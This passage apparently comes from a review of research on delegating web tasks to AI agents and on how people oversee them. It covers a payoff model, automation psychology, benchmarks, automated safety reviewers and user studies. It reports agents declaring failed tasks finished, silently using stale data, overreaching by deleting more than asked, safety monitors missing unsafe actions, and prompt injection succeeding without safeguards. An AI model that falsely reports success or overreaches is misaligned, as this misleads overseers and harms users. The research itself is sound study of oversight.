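The paper's example values make this easier to see. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to the employer, failure costs them 6 and 12, and the employer counts 30 percent of her effort. For a worker halfway up the efficiency scale, the formulas give these results:

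| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with the highest verification reliability on the scale | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Unchecked delegation makes this worker better off and her employer worse off, even though she judges the AI correctly and isn't careless by her own standards. She starts checking when verification reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.18, but the employer is better off than before delegation only above about 0.37. Between those values, she checks the work but its quality still falls. An employer who sees people checking the agent's work therefore can't conclude that delegation has improved quality.

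A more accurate AI can also lead to worse results. A worker at 0.8 on the efficiency scale who is very poor at verification works by hand when the AI is right 65 percent of the time. At 70 percent, she delegates without checking, so the chance of success drops from her own 75 percent to the AI's 70, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. In an extension of the model, a tight time limit has a similar effect, because some people who would have worked by hand no longer have time to. Paying workers for verification that the employer can observe reduces the harm, though a company would need a way to tell whether a worker checked a supplier's page or only opened it.

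Huang and colleagues tried their formulas on data from one clinician reading X-rays. In 38 cases, the clinician was fully right 44.7 percent of the time alone and 39.5 percent with the AI's output, while the AI alone was fully right 36.8 percent of the time. Under the fitted model, this clinician should work without the AI. That result fits the figures only after some generous adjustments. Recorded times were longer with the AI than without it until they subtracted an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They also dropped cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, because the model does not allow for such false alarms. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a validation, which seems right.

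The model treats verification reliability as fixed, so workers neither gain nor lose skill. It also assumes that a worker who detects an error can always redo the task, which matters at least as much for web tasks. This assumption fails once the agent has submitted an order, so only checks made before submission would count fully towards the chance of catching an error.

The conflict of interest is also relevant to who is accountable for the result. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as accountable for work that a person delegates to it. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker checks the work because she loses something if it fails, so making the agent accountable would remove her reason to check.

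In both the cost test and the model, checking happens after the agent's work. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step, the work of verification moves elsewhere. Somebody must set the agent's permissions beforehand, keep records during the run and repair any damage afterwards. The clerk's 6 minutes may therefore be only part of v, with the rest falling on the IT department or on a colleague who has to phone the supplier.

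Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found that 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 were clear about where the checkpoints are and 2 about how to recover from errors. They chose the documents for their technical detail, and a company may have controls that it does not describe in public, so the counts don't measure how common such controls are. Judging by these counts, though, a company comparing products will often struggle to estimate v and r from the documentation.

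### How many agents one person can supervise

If the clerk no longer watches every click, she can start a second order while the first is running. Researchers on human–robot interaction estimate how many machines one person can handle with a quantity called fan-out:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs the person again. Attention time is how long the person then spends on it. The 1 is added for the robot the person is attending to while the others work.

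In the cost test, each order takes 10 minutes of the clerk's attention, 4 to specify it and 6 to check it. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes on each order, the fan-out, the number of agents she can keep busy, is 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4. She can then finish four orders in 40 minutes, the time she would need to complete one by hand.

This assumes that every order takes equally long, that two agents never need her at once, and that she can switch between orders without remembering where each one stood. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time, repairs add an average of 2.8 minutes per order. The fan-out is then about 3.3, so she can manage three agents with a little time to spare.

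The clerk's output depends on how much time she spends on each order, so a higher fan-out does not necessarily mean more finished orders. If the agents needed 10 minutes instead of 30, the fan-out would fall to 2, but she would still finish six orders an hour because each would still take 10 minutes of her time. If she skipped the checks, the fan-out would rise to 8.5 and she could start 15 orders an hour, but three of them would be wrong.

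The formula fits web agents less well than robots because it depends on knowing when the agent needs help. An agent that has compared the wrong prices can carry on without visible signs of trouble. Its unattended time appears to be 30 minutes, even though its work stopped being acceptable after five. Fan-out is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload among ten challenges that could affect the performance of military operators who supervise automated systems. A clerk with four finished orders waiting has a milder version of that problem, but it may still shorten her checks.

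### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Long before language models, psychologists doubted that people could supervise machines well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants that run automatically most of the time. In her account, designers see the operator as unreliable and automate every task they can. The operator does the rest, chiefly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. The irony is that automation removes the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder.

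Taking over is harder for the operator because he is out of practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge about the plant becomes harder to recall. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and he steps in just when something unusual is happening.

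Even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An attentive operator still has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". He must judge whether automatic control is working properly, although the company installed it because it does the job better than he does. The computer may also decide faster, and on more factors, than he can follow.

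Most web tasks can wait, unlike the running of a power station, and this helps the clerk. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and causes little loss, and pausing an agent halfway through a form usually meets both conditions. The clerk can return to the same page ten minutes later unless the session has expired or the price has changed. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her warnings about having to take over suddenly therefore apply only weakly to the chair order before it is submitted, but they apply more strongly if the clerk has several agents waiting and a deadline at noon.

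The exact half-hour limit probably doesn't apply to watching an agent, because it comes from studies of displays on which very little happens, while an agent's browser changes every few seconds. Watching is still hard for the clerk because nearly all of these changes are unimportant. But she doesn't have to catch an error as it happens, since she can read the trace later at her own speed. Actions that can't be undone still need an approval prompt, because reading the trace later would be too late to stop them.

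Whether checking is impossible depends on the error. A user doesn't need to be better than the agent at anything to compare 40 with 4, and can open a link to confirm a price. But if the agent has picked three suppliers out of 300, the user can't confirm that they are the right three without repeating much of the search. The user can only judge whether they look acceptable, which is all that Bainbridge expected of operators. When operators have to follow how a computer makes decisions, Bainbridge recommended that it use methods and criteria they can understand, even if these are technically less efficient. Magentic-UI makes this tradeoff by writing its plans in plain language.

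The argument about skill partly applies to web agents. Filling in a purchasing form takes little physical skill, so losing that skill hardly matters. But a clerk who places orders also learns things like which supplier adds a delivery charge at the last step, and a successor who has only approved orders may never learn them. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the plants of her day, which relied on supervisors who had once controlled them by hand. For web agents, this loss of knowledge is a plausible prediction about the coming years, but its speed can't be worked out from theory alone.

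Two of Bainbridge's smaller observations apply to web agents. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users who face constant approval prompts may likewise approve them without reading, as Shi and DiFranzo also warn. Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A web agent hides a fault in this way if it can't open one supplier's site and takes an old price from a comparison site without telling the clerk. The finished table looks complete, so the clerk has no reason to suspect that price.

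### Levels of automation

Bainbridge described what goes wrong when people supervise machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a way to decide what to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

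For decisions and actions, the levels of automation run from 1 to 10. At level 1, the person gets no help from the computer. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7, it acts and then notifies her. At level 10, it decides everything and acts without involving her. For each design, Parasuraman and colleagues ask how it affects the person's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the system too readily. Then they consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

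Much of this applies to the chair order. The company could let the agent collect prices and add up totals without interruption, because the clerk can check both later. It could keep the final submission at level 5, which amounts to an approval prompt. A standing rule that lets the agent save drafts would be closer to level 7, provided the clerk is told about them. The model gives a company a reason to set permissions for each type of action rather than for the agent as a whole.

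The boundaries between the stages are less clear on the web. An agent that opens the first search result and ignores the second is acquiring information but also making a choice. If it never opens the page with the delivery charges, the clerk won't discover that omission through level 5 control over the submission.

Researchers also dispute how well such models describe real work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. A purchasing department differs from a control room, but its clerks also answer the phone and share accounts with colleagues, which the scale does not cover.

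*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task with various levels of automation. The automation failed several times. People benefited most when the system carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. After a failure, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Since carrying out actions is mainly what people delegate to a web agent, this result gives reason to expect that they will have difficulty taking over when the agent fails.

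In the same experiment, performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a reason for caution about co-planning, but the participants were controlling a process that changed as they worked, whereas a clerk can edit a plan before anything has started. Only tests with web agents can settle whether planning together also hurts performance in her situation.

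## Automated tests: what web agents do alone and with a simulated user

Whether a task is worth delegating depends on how likely the agent is to get it right. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that an agent attempts, usually unsupervised, and a program scores. Benchmarks define success differently, so the same success rate can mean very different things.

### How a benchmark scores a web task

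If a question has one right answer, a program can compare the agent's answer with a stored one. GAIA tests agents this way on 465 questions that may require browsing, calculating or reading a file. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on live websites such as Booking.com, and a language model judges success from the agent's answer and screenshots. Such tasks can go out of date. Mozannar and colleagues had to change the dates in some from 2024 to 2025 before Magentic-UI could attempt them.

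If a task requires changing a record, such as an order, the scorer can inspect the website's stored data after the run. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) do this with BreakingWeb, a benchmark that runs on seven websites they host themselves. Each task lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. In one task, the agent must mark five unread invoice emails as read. It earns partial credit but fails the task if it marks only four, and it also fails if it marks all five and an unrelated message. The agent may complete the task in any way, and its own claim of success doesn't affect the score.

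The same runs can score very differently on full completion and on partial credit. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 ten insurance claims to approve. It handled one entirely correctly, a success rate of 10 percent. But each claim had four conditions: the right amount, a single approval, no other changes, and a final report that matched the record. Sonnet 5 met 30 of the 40, or 75 percent. It got the amount wrong in nine of the ten runs, the mistake an insurer would care about most.

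Partial credit helps developers see progress on long tasks that agents rarely finish. For someone delegating a task, the full completion rate is usually more informative, because a chair order with the right supplier, price and address is still wrong if the quantity is wrong.

Full-completion scores and scores that include partial credit are easy to confuse in reports on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks in which information can change midway. In the paper that introduced it in June 2026, the best model fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for its newer GPT-6 Astra, but that includes partial credit. Astra may well be much better, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures because they were scored differently.

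A scorer that checks only for the requested result will also miss overreach. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) started with 40 ordinary computer tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. From these they made 45 new versions by adding something the agent had to leave intact. In one, the user asks the agent to clear her YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. The agent achieved the requested result in all 45 versions but broke a safety condition in 17, so its score fell from 100 percent to 62.2 percent when the safety conditions were counted.

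Scoring software also makes mistakes. Kadu and colleagues tested theirs by having another company's AI agent design corrupted records of runs, and the software accepted 12 of the 39 as clean. They dispute some of the expected verdicts, but they also found that software defects had affected some of their earlier scores.

Results also depend on how a website is built. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, built the same 60 kinds of buttons, menus and other controls in plain web code and with eight popular software libraries. A mid-range model succeeded 91 percent of the time with the plain code and 68 percent with the worst library. Gao was developing an alternative to these libraries, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. Still, a company's purchasing system could easily be harder for an agent than the sites in a benchmark.

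### When a website behaves unexpectedly

BreakingWeb measures how web agents perform when something goes wrong on a website. Each of its 519 tasks runs once on the normal site and once on an altered one, with the same request and definition of success. The altered site might return a temporary error, contain a decoy record, hide a button, or display "Saved" without saving anything. Yin and colleagues allowed only alterations that a competent user could notice and work around.

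In tests of six agents that read each page as text, success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points on the altered sites. The strongest agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 72.1 percent of the normal tasks and 44.5 percent of the altered ones.

People did better, completing 66.4 percent of the altered tasks on their first attempt and 75.0 percent when they immediately repeated the same task. Comparing 75.0 percent with the strongest agent's 44.5 percent exaggerates people's advantage, because the agents had no second attempt. People also attempted only 140 of the tasks, while the agent's figure covers all 519. The drop from normal to altered sites is a fairer comparison. It was 10 points for people on their first attempt and 27.6 points for the strongest agent. Even on the normal sites, people failed nearly a quarter of the tasks the first time, so human performance isn't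 a perfect standard either.

The agents often reported finishing tasks they had failed, which matters more for oversight than how often they failed. In 75 percent of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these six agents, the agent declared itself finished although a required change was missing. When the strongest agent reported finishing on an altered site, it had failed 54 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the weakest.

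In one run, an agent had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, and the site showed a false success message. At its fifth step, the agent declared the task finished without opening the order to check its status. In a case like this, a clerk who read the trace would probably see the same false message, so she would have to open the order to find the mistake.

These rates don't measure how often agents wrongly report that they have finished a task on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose the faults and included many false success messages. The agents also ran on models older than Claude Opus 5. But the results suggest that making the agent reload the record before it reports success would be an easy improvement.

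Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots. The agents completed between 5.6 and 15.8 percent of the altered tasks. Two of the three failed mainly by repeating an action that didn't work, which a user could notice more easily than a false report of success.

She can also use running time as a hint. When Magentic-UI worked alone on WebVoyager, its unsuccessful runs took longer (a median of 237 seconds, compared with 114 for successful ones), probably because it was trying several approaches. A long run is a reason to check more carefully, but a short one doesn't guarantee success, as the five-step return shows.

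### When information changes during a task

A supplier might raise a price after an agent reads it but before the agent fills in the order form. Kadu and colleagues studied this problem in simulated office software. Their program changed one value after the agent had seen it, without announcing the change. The agent could always go back to the original page and find the new value.

In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to use a person's email, calendar and a booking site to choose and confirm a clinic appointment. The location of a session changed during the booking. The researchers ran the same 16 bookings with three versions of the confirmation step:

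| What the agent saw before confirming | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs that had the reminder but not the new location. Showing the location may have helped because it contradicted what the agent had read earlier, or because it saved the agent, which was limited to 48 actions, from having to look. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

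In an earlier round, Opus 5 booked correctly in all ten runs with refreshed information at the review step and in none of the ten runs without it. Kadu and colleagues use that round to generate hypotheses and base their conclusions on the later tests.

In the second task, which involved insurance claims, the agent had to approve the amount claimed minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), up to the policy's current limit. Suppose a customer claims 900 euros, the deductible is 100 and the limit falls from 1,000 to 600 during the task. The agent should approve 600 euros, but it will approve 800 if it relies on the old limit.

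Here Opus 5 got all ten claims right without help because it reopened the policy every time. Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the review page showed the current policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved from none to five with the same page. Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant in its own planned test, but not after correcting for all twelve tests in the paper. Gemini's improvement was not significant even before that correction.

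Opus 5 may have checked the policy but not the clinic because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. Kadu and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, the clerk could easily add "use the prices shown when you fill in the form" to her request. A purchasing system could also show the current price and delivery charge on the last page, where both she and the agent would see them.

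### Automated reviewers and other safeguards

In automated review, a second model may stop an action before it does harm. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested how well such reviewers recognise unsafe actions. They collected 324 proposed actions, and people labelled each one as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. Each reviewer saw the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action. The best of four reviewers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human labels 79.9 percent of the time.

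That average includes many easy cases. Gemini correctly labelled all 49 actions from ordinary task runs, but no reviewer correctly labelled more than 57 percent of the 58 actions from the tasks with something to protect. These cases are harder because the unsafe action often looks like progress. For example, deleting the whole browser history does clear the YouTube history, but it also deletes everything else.

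Results from one test may not carry over to another, either. A reviewer called DeAction was 84 percent accurate on the benchmark its developers introduced with it, but 58 percent accurate here. It identified 21 percent of the unsafe actions.

In full tasks, even the best reviewer made little difference. The agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely without it, and 28 safely and 15 unsafely with it. The reviewer stopped the other two, one of which had been unsafe without it and one safe. It also turned one unsafe run into a safe one. Differences this small could be due to chance.

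When the reviewer blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again twice before the run ended. No person saw the blocked action. A product that passes doubtful actions to its user might do better if the user can recognise the danger, but they still wouldn't see the unsafe actions that the reviewer allowed.

The Magentic-UI safeguards described earlier stopped the attacks in the system's safety tests. When Mozannar and colleagues switched the safeguards off, only prompt injection succeeded. The GPT-4o model behind the agent still resisted social engineering, including fake browser updates and excessive requests for account permissions.

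The safety tests and OSGuard deal with different dangers. Isolation can keep an attacker away from passwords that the agent doesn't need, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting too much browser history, because the agent needs access to that history to do what the user asked.

### What a simulated user adds

Apart from Magentic-UI's safety tests, none of these tests let the agent consult a user. Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated user for 162 GAIA questions. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, answered 30.3 percent correctly alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user who had extra information.

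The extra information was a human-written plan for solving each question. For example, one GAIA question involves looking up the identification number of a plant or fungus group in a database and calculating the check digit it would have if it were an ISBN. A plan for this question might include where to find the number and which calculation to use. The simulated user also ran on GPT-4o, so its advantage came from the plan, not a better model.

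Many of these plans contained the answer, so Mozannar and colleagues changed the simulated user's instructions to make it guide the agent only indirectly. The simulated user still gave away the answer in 6 percent of the tasks in which Magentic-UI produced a final answer.

Magentic-UI asked the simulated user for help in only 10 percent of tasks, but the simulated user also gave feedback on the plan before the agent started work. When the agent failed to produce a final answer, the simulated user supplied one. This happened in 18 percent of tasks, or about 29 questions, while the total improvement was about 35 questions. The number of correct answers among those 29 can't be determined from the overall score, but they could account for much of the gain. The 51.9 percent is therefore the combined score of the agent and a well-informed helper.

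In a second version, the simulated user had no extra information but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agent's. Accuracy rose to 42.6 percent, and the agent asked for help in 4.3 percent of tasks. When Magentic-UI itself ran on o4-mini without a simulated user, it scored 42.5 percent on a different set of GAIA questions. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that using the stronger model for the agent might have helped about as much as using it for the simulated user.

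A clerk has some of the informed helper's advantages. She may know which supplier adds a delivery charge on the last page, and a short comment on the plan could keep the agent from missing it. But she seldom has a full set of correct steps for a new task. If she did, she could save them as a plan for the agent and would need to answer fewer of its questions.

### Why a simulated user is a poor test of oversight

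Real people can step in at any time and offer any kind of help, so Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback. But people can also ignore a question, skim a plan or approve an action without looking at it, so their help could be worth less than the simulated user's.

The program sends the simulated user a plan or a question and waits for the reply. The simulated user has no phone calls or other orders to handle, so it can't miss a request because it was busy. It also doesn't make its twentieth decision after an hour of tedious approvals, as the clerk might. The test doesn't count the time spent reading plans and questions, although for the clerk that time is one of the main burdens of delegation.

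Misplaced trust is hard to simulate for a similar reason. After 30 correct orders, the clerk may stop opening the suppliers' pages and miss the error in the thirty-first. A simulated user that starts each task afresh has no earlier successes to make it stop checking. It can still accept a wrong answer, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes, but that doesn't reproduce the clerk's lapse, because she could have found the error if she had looked.

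Researchers could instruct the model to act tired, or to approve every third request without reading it. They could then calculate how much damage such habits would do, which might help designers. But they would be assuming the rate of careless approvals, so they couldn't learn from the test how often people approve carelessly.

Real users also act for reasons that a test designer might not think of. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI, one noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, recognised that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust the result anyway.

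Collaborative Gym, a framework that helped inspire Magentic-UI's simulated-user test, has one condition with simulated users and another with real people. The simulated condition is useful for finding faults in the agent, such as a failure to ask for a missing date, before real people test it. Only the condition with real people can show whether they answer the agent's questions and read what it sends them.

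## Experiments on planning, watching and approving

Microsoft also tested Magentic-UI with real people, but only 12, for an hour each. All had some experience with AI agents, but none had used this one. Each participant ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, saving a recipe site's tuna appetiser recipes to a file in alphabetical order, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They thought aloud as they worked, then filled in a questionnaire and answered further questions.

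Most of the 12 participants found the system easy to use, and it scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. But only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently, and eight complained that it was slow. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the controls improved anyone's results. It is more useful as a record of how people used them, and larger experiments have tested some of the same behaviour.

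### Planning before the agent acts

Seven participants edited a plan before the agent started, usually to add a personal preference. Five found the plans wordy or complained that one step contained several ideas. Ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. Three noticed that the agent had not applied their changes, and one of them said it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Users who correct a plan therefore still have to check that the agent follows the correction.

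He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied how users' involvement in an agent's planning and execution affected the result and their trust in it. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, including planning a trip, booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

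Involvement helped users repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, so the agent performed better. But it did not lead them to trust correct results and doubt wrong ones. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort, made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. This last effect is a milder version of the older control-task result, in which people and a system did worse when they generated options together.

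In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four oversight strategies on live websites with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed engaged. The researchers measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often participants intervened successfully once they could see one. They also collected participants' ratings, including ratings of trust.

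The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping or correcting the remaining ones did not improve as much. No strategy was best on every rating, and the differences between strategies that depended on context were clearest for trust.

Participants' comments help explain why correction was hard. They had to recognise when a decision was needed, as well as have a control for acting on it. In Magentic-UI, for example, a clerk can press the pause button while the agent copies a chair price that leaves out delivery, but nothing on the screen indicates that this is the time to do so.

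The problems that remain after planning may also be harder to spot. A clerk who reads the plan can correct an obvious misunderstanding, such as a search for the wrong chair. If the agent misreads a price on the third site, she can only catch the error later, because the plan didn't include the price. If planning mostly removes the obvious problems, people could seem no better at intervening simply because the remaining problems are harder to spot. Chen and colleagues' main results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

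The two experiments measured different things, so their findings on planning don't necessarily conflict. Suppose 30 of 100 orders go wrong when the agent follows its own plan, and 15 when users correct the plan first. Planning has halved the errors, but if users trust all 100 results in both cases, they are no better at telling which orders are wrong. They might even trust the results more because they helped write the plan.

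Magentic-UI's designers hoped that users who had agreed to a plan would not need to watch the run as closely. He and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Editing the plan is probably worth a few minutes because it prevents errors, but a user who has edited it still doesn't know whether she can skip the final check.

### Watching the agent on deceptive websites

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs meant to make people act against their own interests, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing or an extra item added to the cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether 22 people avoided more dark patterns when watching an agent than when working alone. They built websites with 16 kinds of dark pattern, one for each task.

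Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator do the other eight. The study used recorded videos of Operator's runs to avoid long waits and differences between runs. Participants could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. They could not take over and correct the agent.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people avoided the dark pattern more often under supervision in 10 of the 16 tasks and slightly less often in two. In the other four, everybody avoided it in both conditions. Tang and colleagues nevertheless report that supervision helped in 14 tasks. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by roughly nine percentage points.

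Some improvements were still large. When a site had preselected a harmful option, 33 percent of people working alone avoided it, compared with 80 percent of those watching the agent. For confusingly worded questions, the figures were 45.5 and 81.8 percent.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to human supervision. The experiment compared people working alone with people watching Operator, so the agent itself may have contributed. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided the dark pattern in 11 of the 16 tasks. In those 11, people watching it had little to do but let it continue, and at least 90 percent of them avoided the pattern.

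The other five tasks, in which Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation in the earlier test, are more informative about human judgement. In these tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 54 percent of the time on average when watching and 33 percent when working alone. They did worst when a site made registration look compulsory. Only 25 percent of those watching avoided it, compared with 40 percent of those working alone, though too few people took part for that difference to mean much.

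Participants often avoided the trick by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoidance even if they hadn't noticed the trick. At work, they would still have to finish the job some other way, and the avoidance rates don't account for that extra work.

Watching also led some people to look only at the product the agent had selected and overlook misleading claims about the others. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. People reported noticing no dark pattern 66 percent of the time when watching the agent and 59 percent when working alone. The gap is small, and the route Operator took may have given people watching less to notice, so the comments are better evidence than the percentages.

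A purchasing clerk who watches an agent choose a supplier could have the same problem. She might check the chosen offer carefully without seeing the better one two lines below. To notice what the agent missed, she has to read the page herself as well as follow the agent's actions.

### Too long to watch

Participants in the dark-patterns study had agreed to watch, but an office worker may have other work to do. One user of Magentic-UI said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and several preferred to run tasks in the background. When they came back, two found it hard to work out what had happened.

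*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company about waiting for agents. Most used agents several times a day, for programming, research, or making images and video. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agent's trace illegible, and one without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

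Leaving was also a problem because nobody could predict how long the agent would take. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. So the person supposed to supervise an agent may not be watching when it makes a mistake.

Pu and colleagues then tested a side chat that picked out decisions the agent had made without asking and suggested ideas to explore. Sixteen people built a web application or generated a video with and without it. With the side chat, they spent less time away from the task, felt more involved, and noticed gaps in their own instructions. They also reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the agent's task.

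The experiment did not use purchasing forms, and its participants were probably more used to AI than most office workers. Still, it suggests that checking the decisions an agent reports is a better use of the wait than reading the whole trace. If the agent reported "I compared prices without delivery", the clerk would have one decision to check instead of dozens of screenshots.

### When people step in

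Users of CowPilot, an open-source web agent, can pause it at any step, perform an action themselves and then let it continue. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites CowPilot, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, another system for planning and working with an agent, as designs that performed better with people than on their own. The evidence for Magentic-UI, however, came from a simulated user.

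*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) used CowPilot to study when people intervene. Twenty participants each did 20 tasks, and the resulting 400 task records make up a collection called CowCorpus. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget. Participants chose the other ten themselves, and more than half of those were searches for information.

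People carried out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps on their own tasks. Guo and colleagues give a total of 1,476 human actions, but their averages imply only about 500, so it isn't clear exactly how much work people did.

Participants gave several reasons for stepping in. Some corrected a wrong click or intervened when the agent kept repeating itself. Others helped it with menus or CAPTCHAs, or took over early to prevent a mistake they had seen before. Many stepped in because the agent's actions made them aware of a preference they had not stated. For example, users thought to specify a toothpaste brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. People can't always list their criteria before they see the options, which is a reason not to rely entirely on the plan.

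The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did, when they did it, and whether they handed control back:

- "Takeover" users seldom stepped in. When they did, it was usually late, and they tended to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in.
- "Collaborative" users made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and then returned control to the agent.

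These styles are useful descriptions, but there may not be exactly four. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, and with only 20 participants, replacing a few could have changed the groups. The same person may also be hands-off when looking up baby names but hands-on when paying an invoice.

Guo and colleagues next tested whether a model could predict interventions, so that an agent would interrupt only when the user was likely to step in. They left out the hands-off group and trained models on part of the remaining data. The test set had 251 steps, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The following counts are calculated from the published scores:

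| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Ask at every step | 37 | 214 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 |

The trained Gemma model was right on 85.3 percent of steps, the same as an agent that never asks. It predicted eight interventions with few false alarms but missed the other 29. Gemini predicted twice as many but also interrupted unnecessarily 59 times. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

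The paper reports that training improved the models by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Before training, Gemma was right on only 23.9 percent of steps and would have done far better by never asking.

Predicting when someone will intervene is also different from predicting when she should. If a clerk fails to notice that the agent has left out delivery, her data will contain no intervention at that step. A model trained on her behaviour would learn to continue there, so it could become very good at predicting what she does while repeating her mistakes.

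Guo and colleagues built the predictions into a new version of CowPilot, called PlowPilot. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated CowPilot. Only four people had used both versions, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to a version. The ratings covered effort, control and perceived speed, so they don't measure whether PlowPilot's users caught more mistakes.

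### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared standing rules with approval of each action and automated review. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. They all saw the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven were overreach.

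One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group of 44, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

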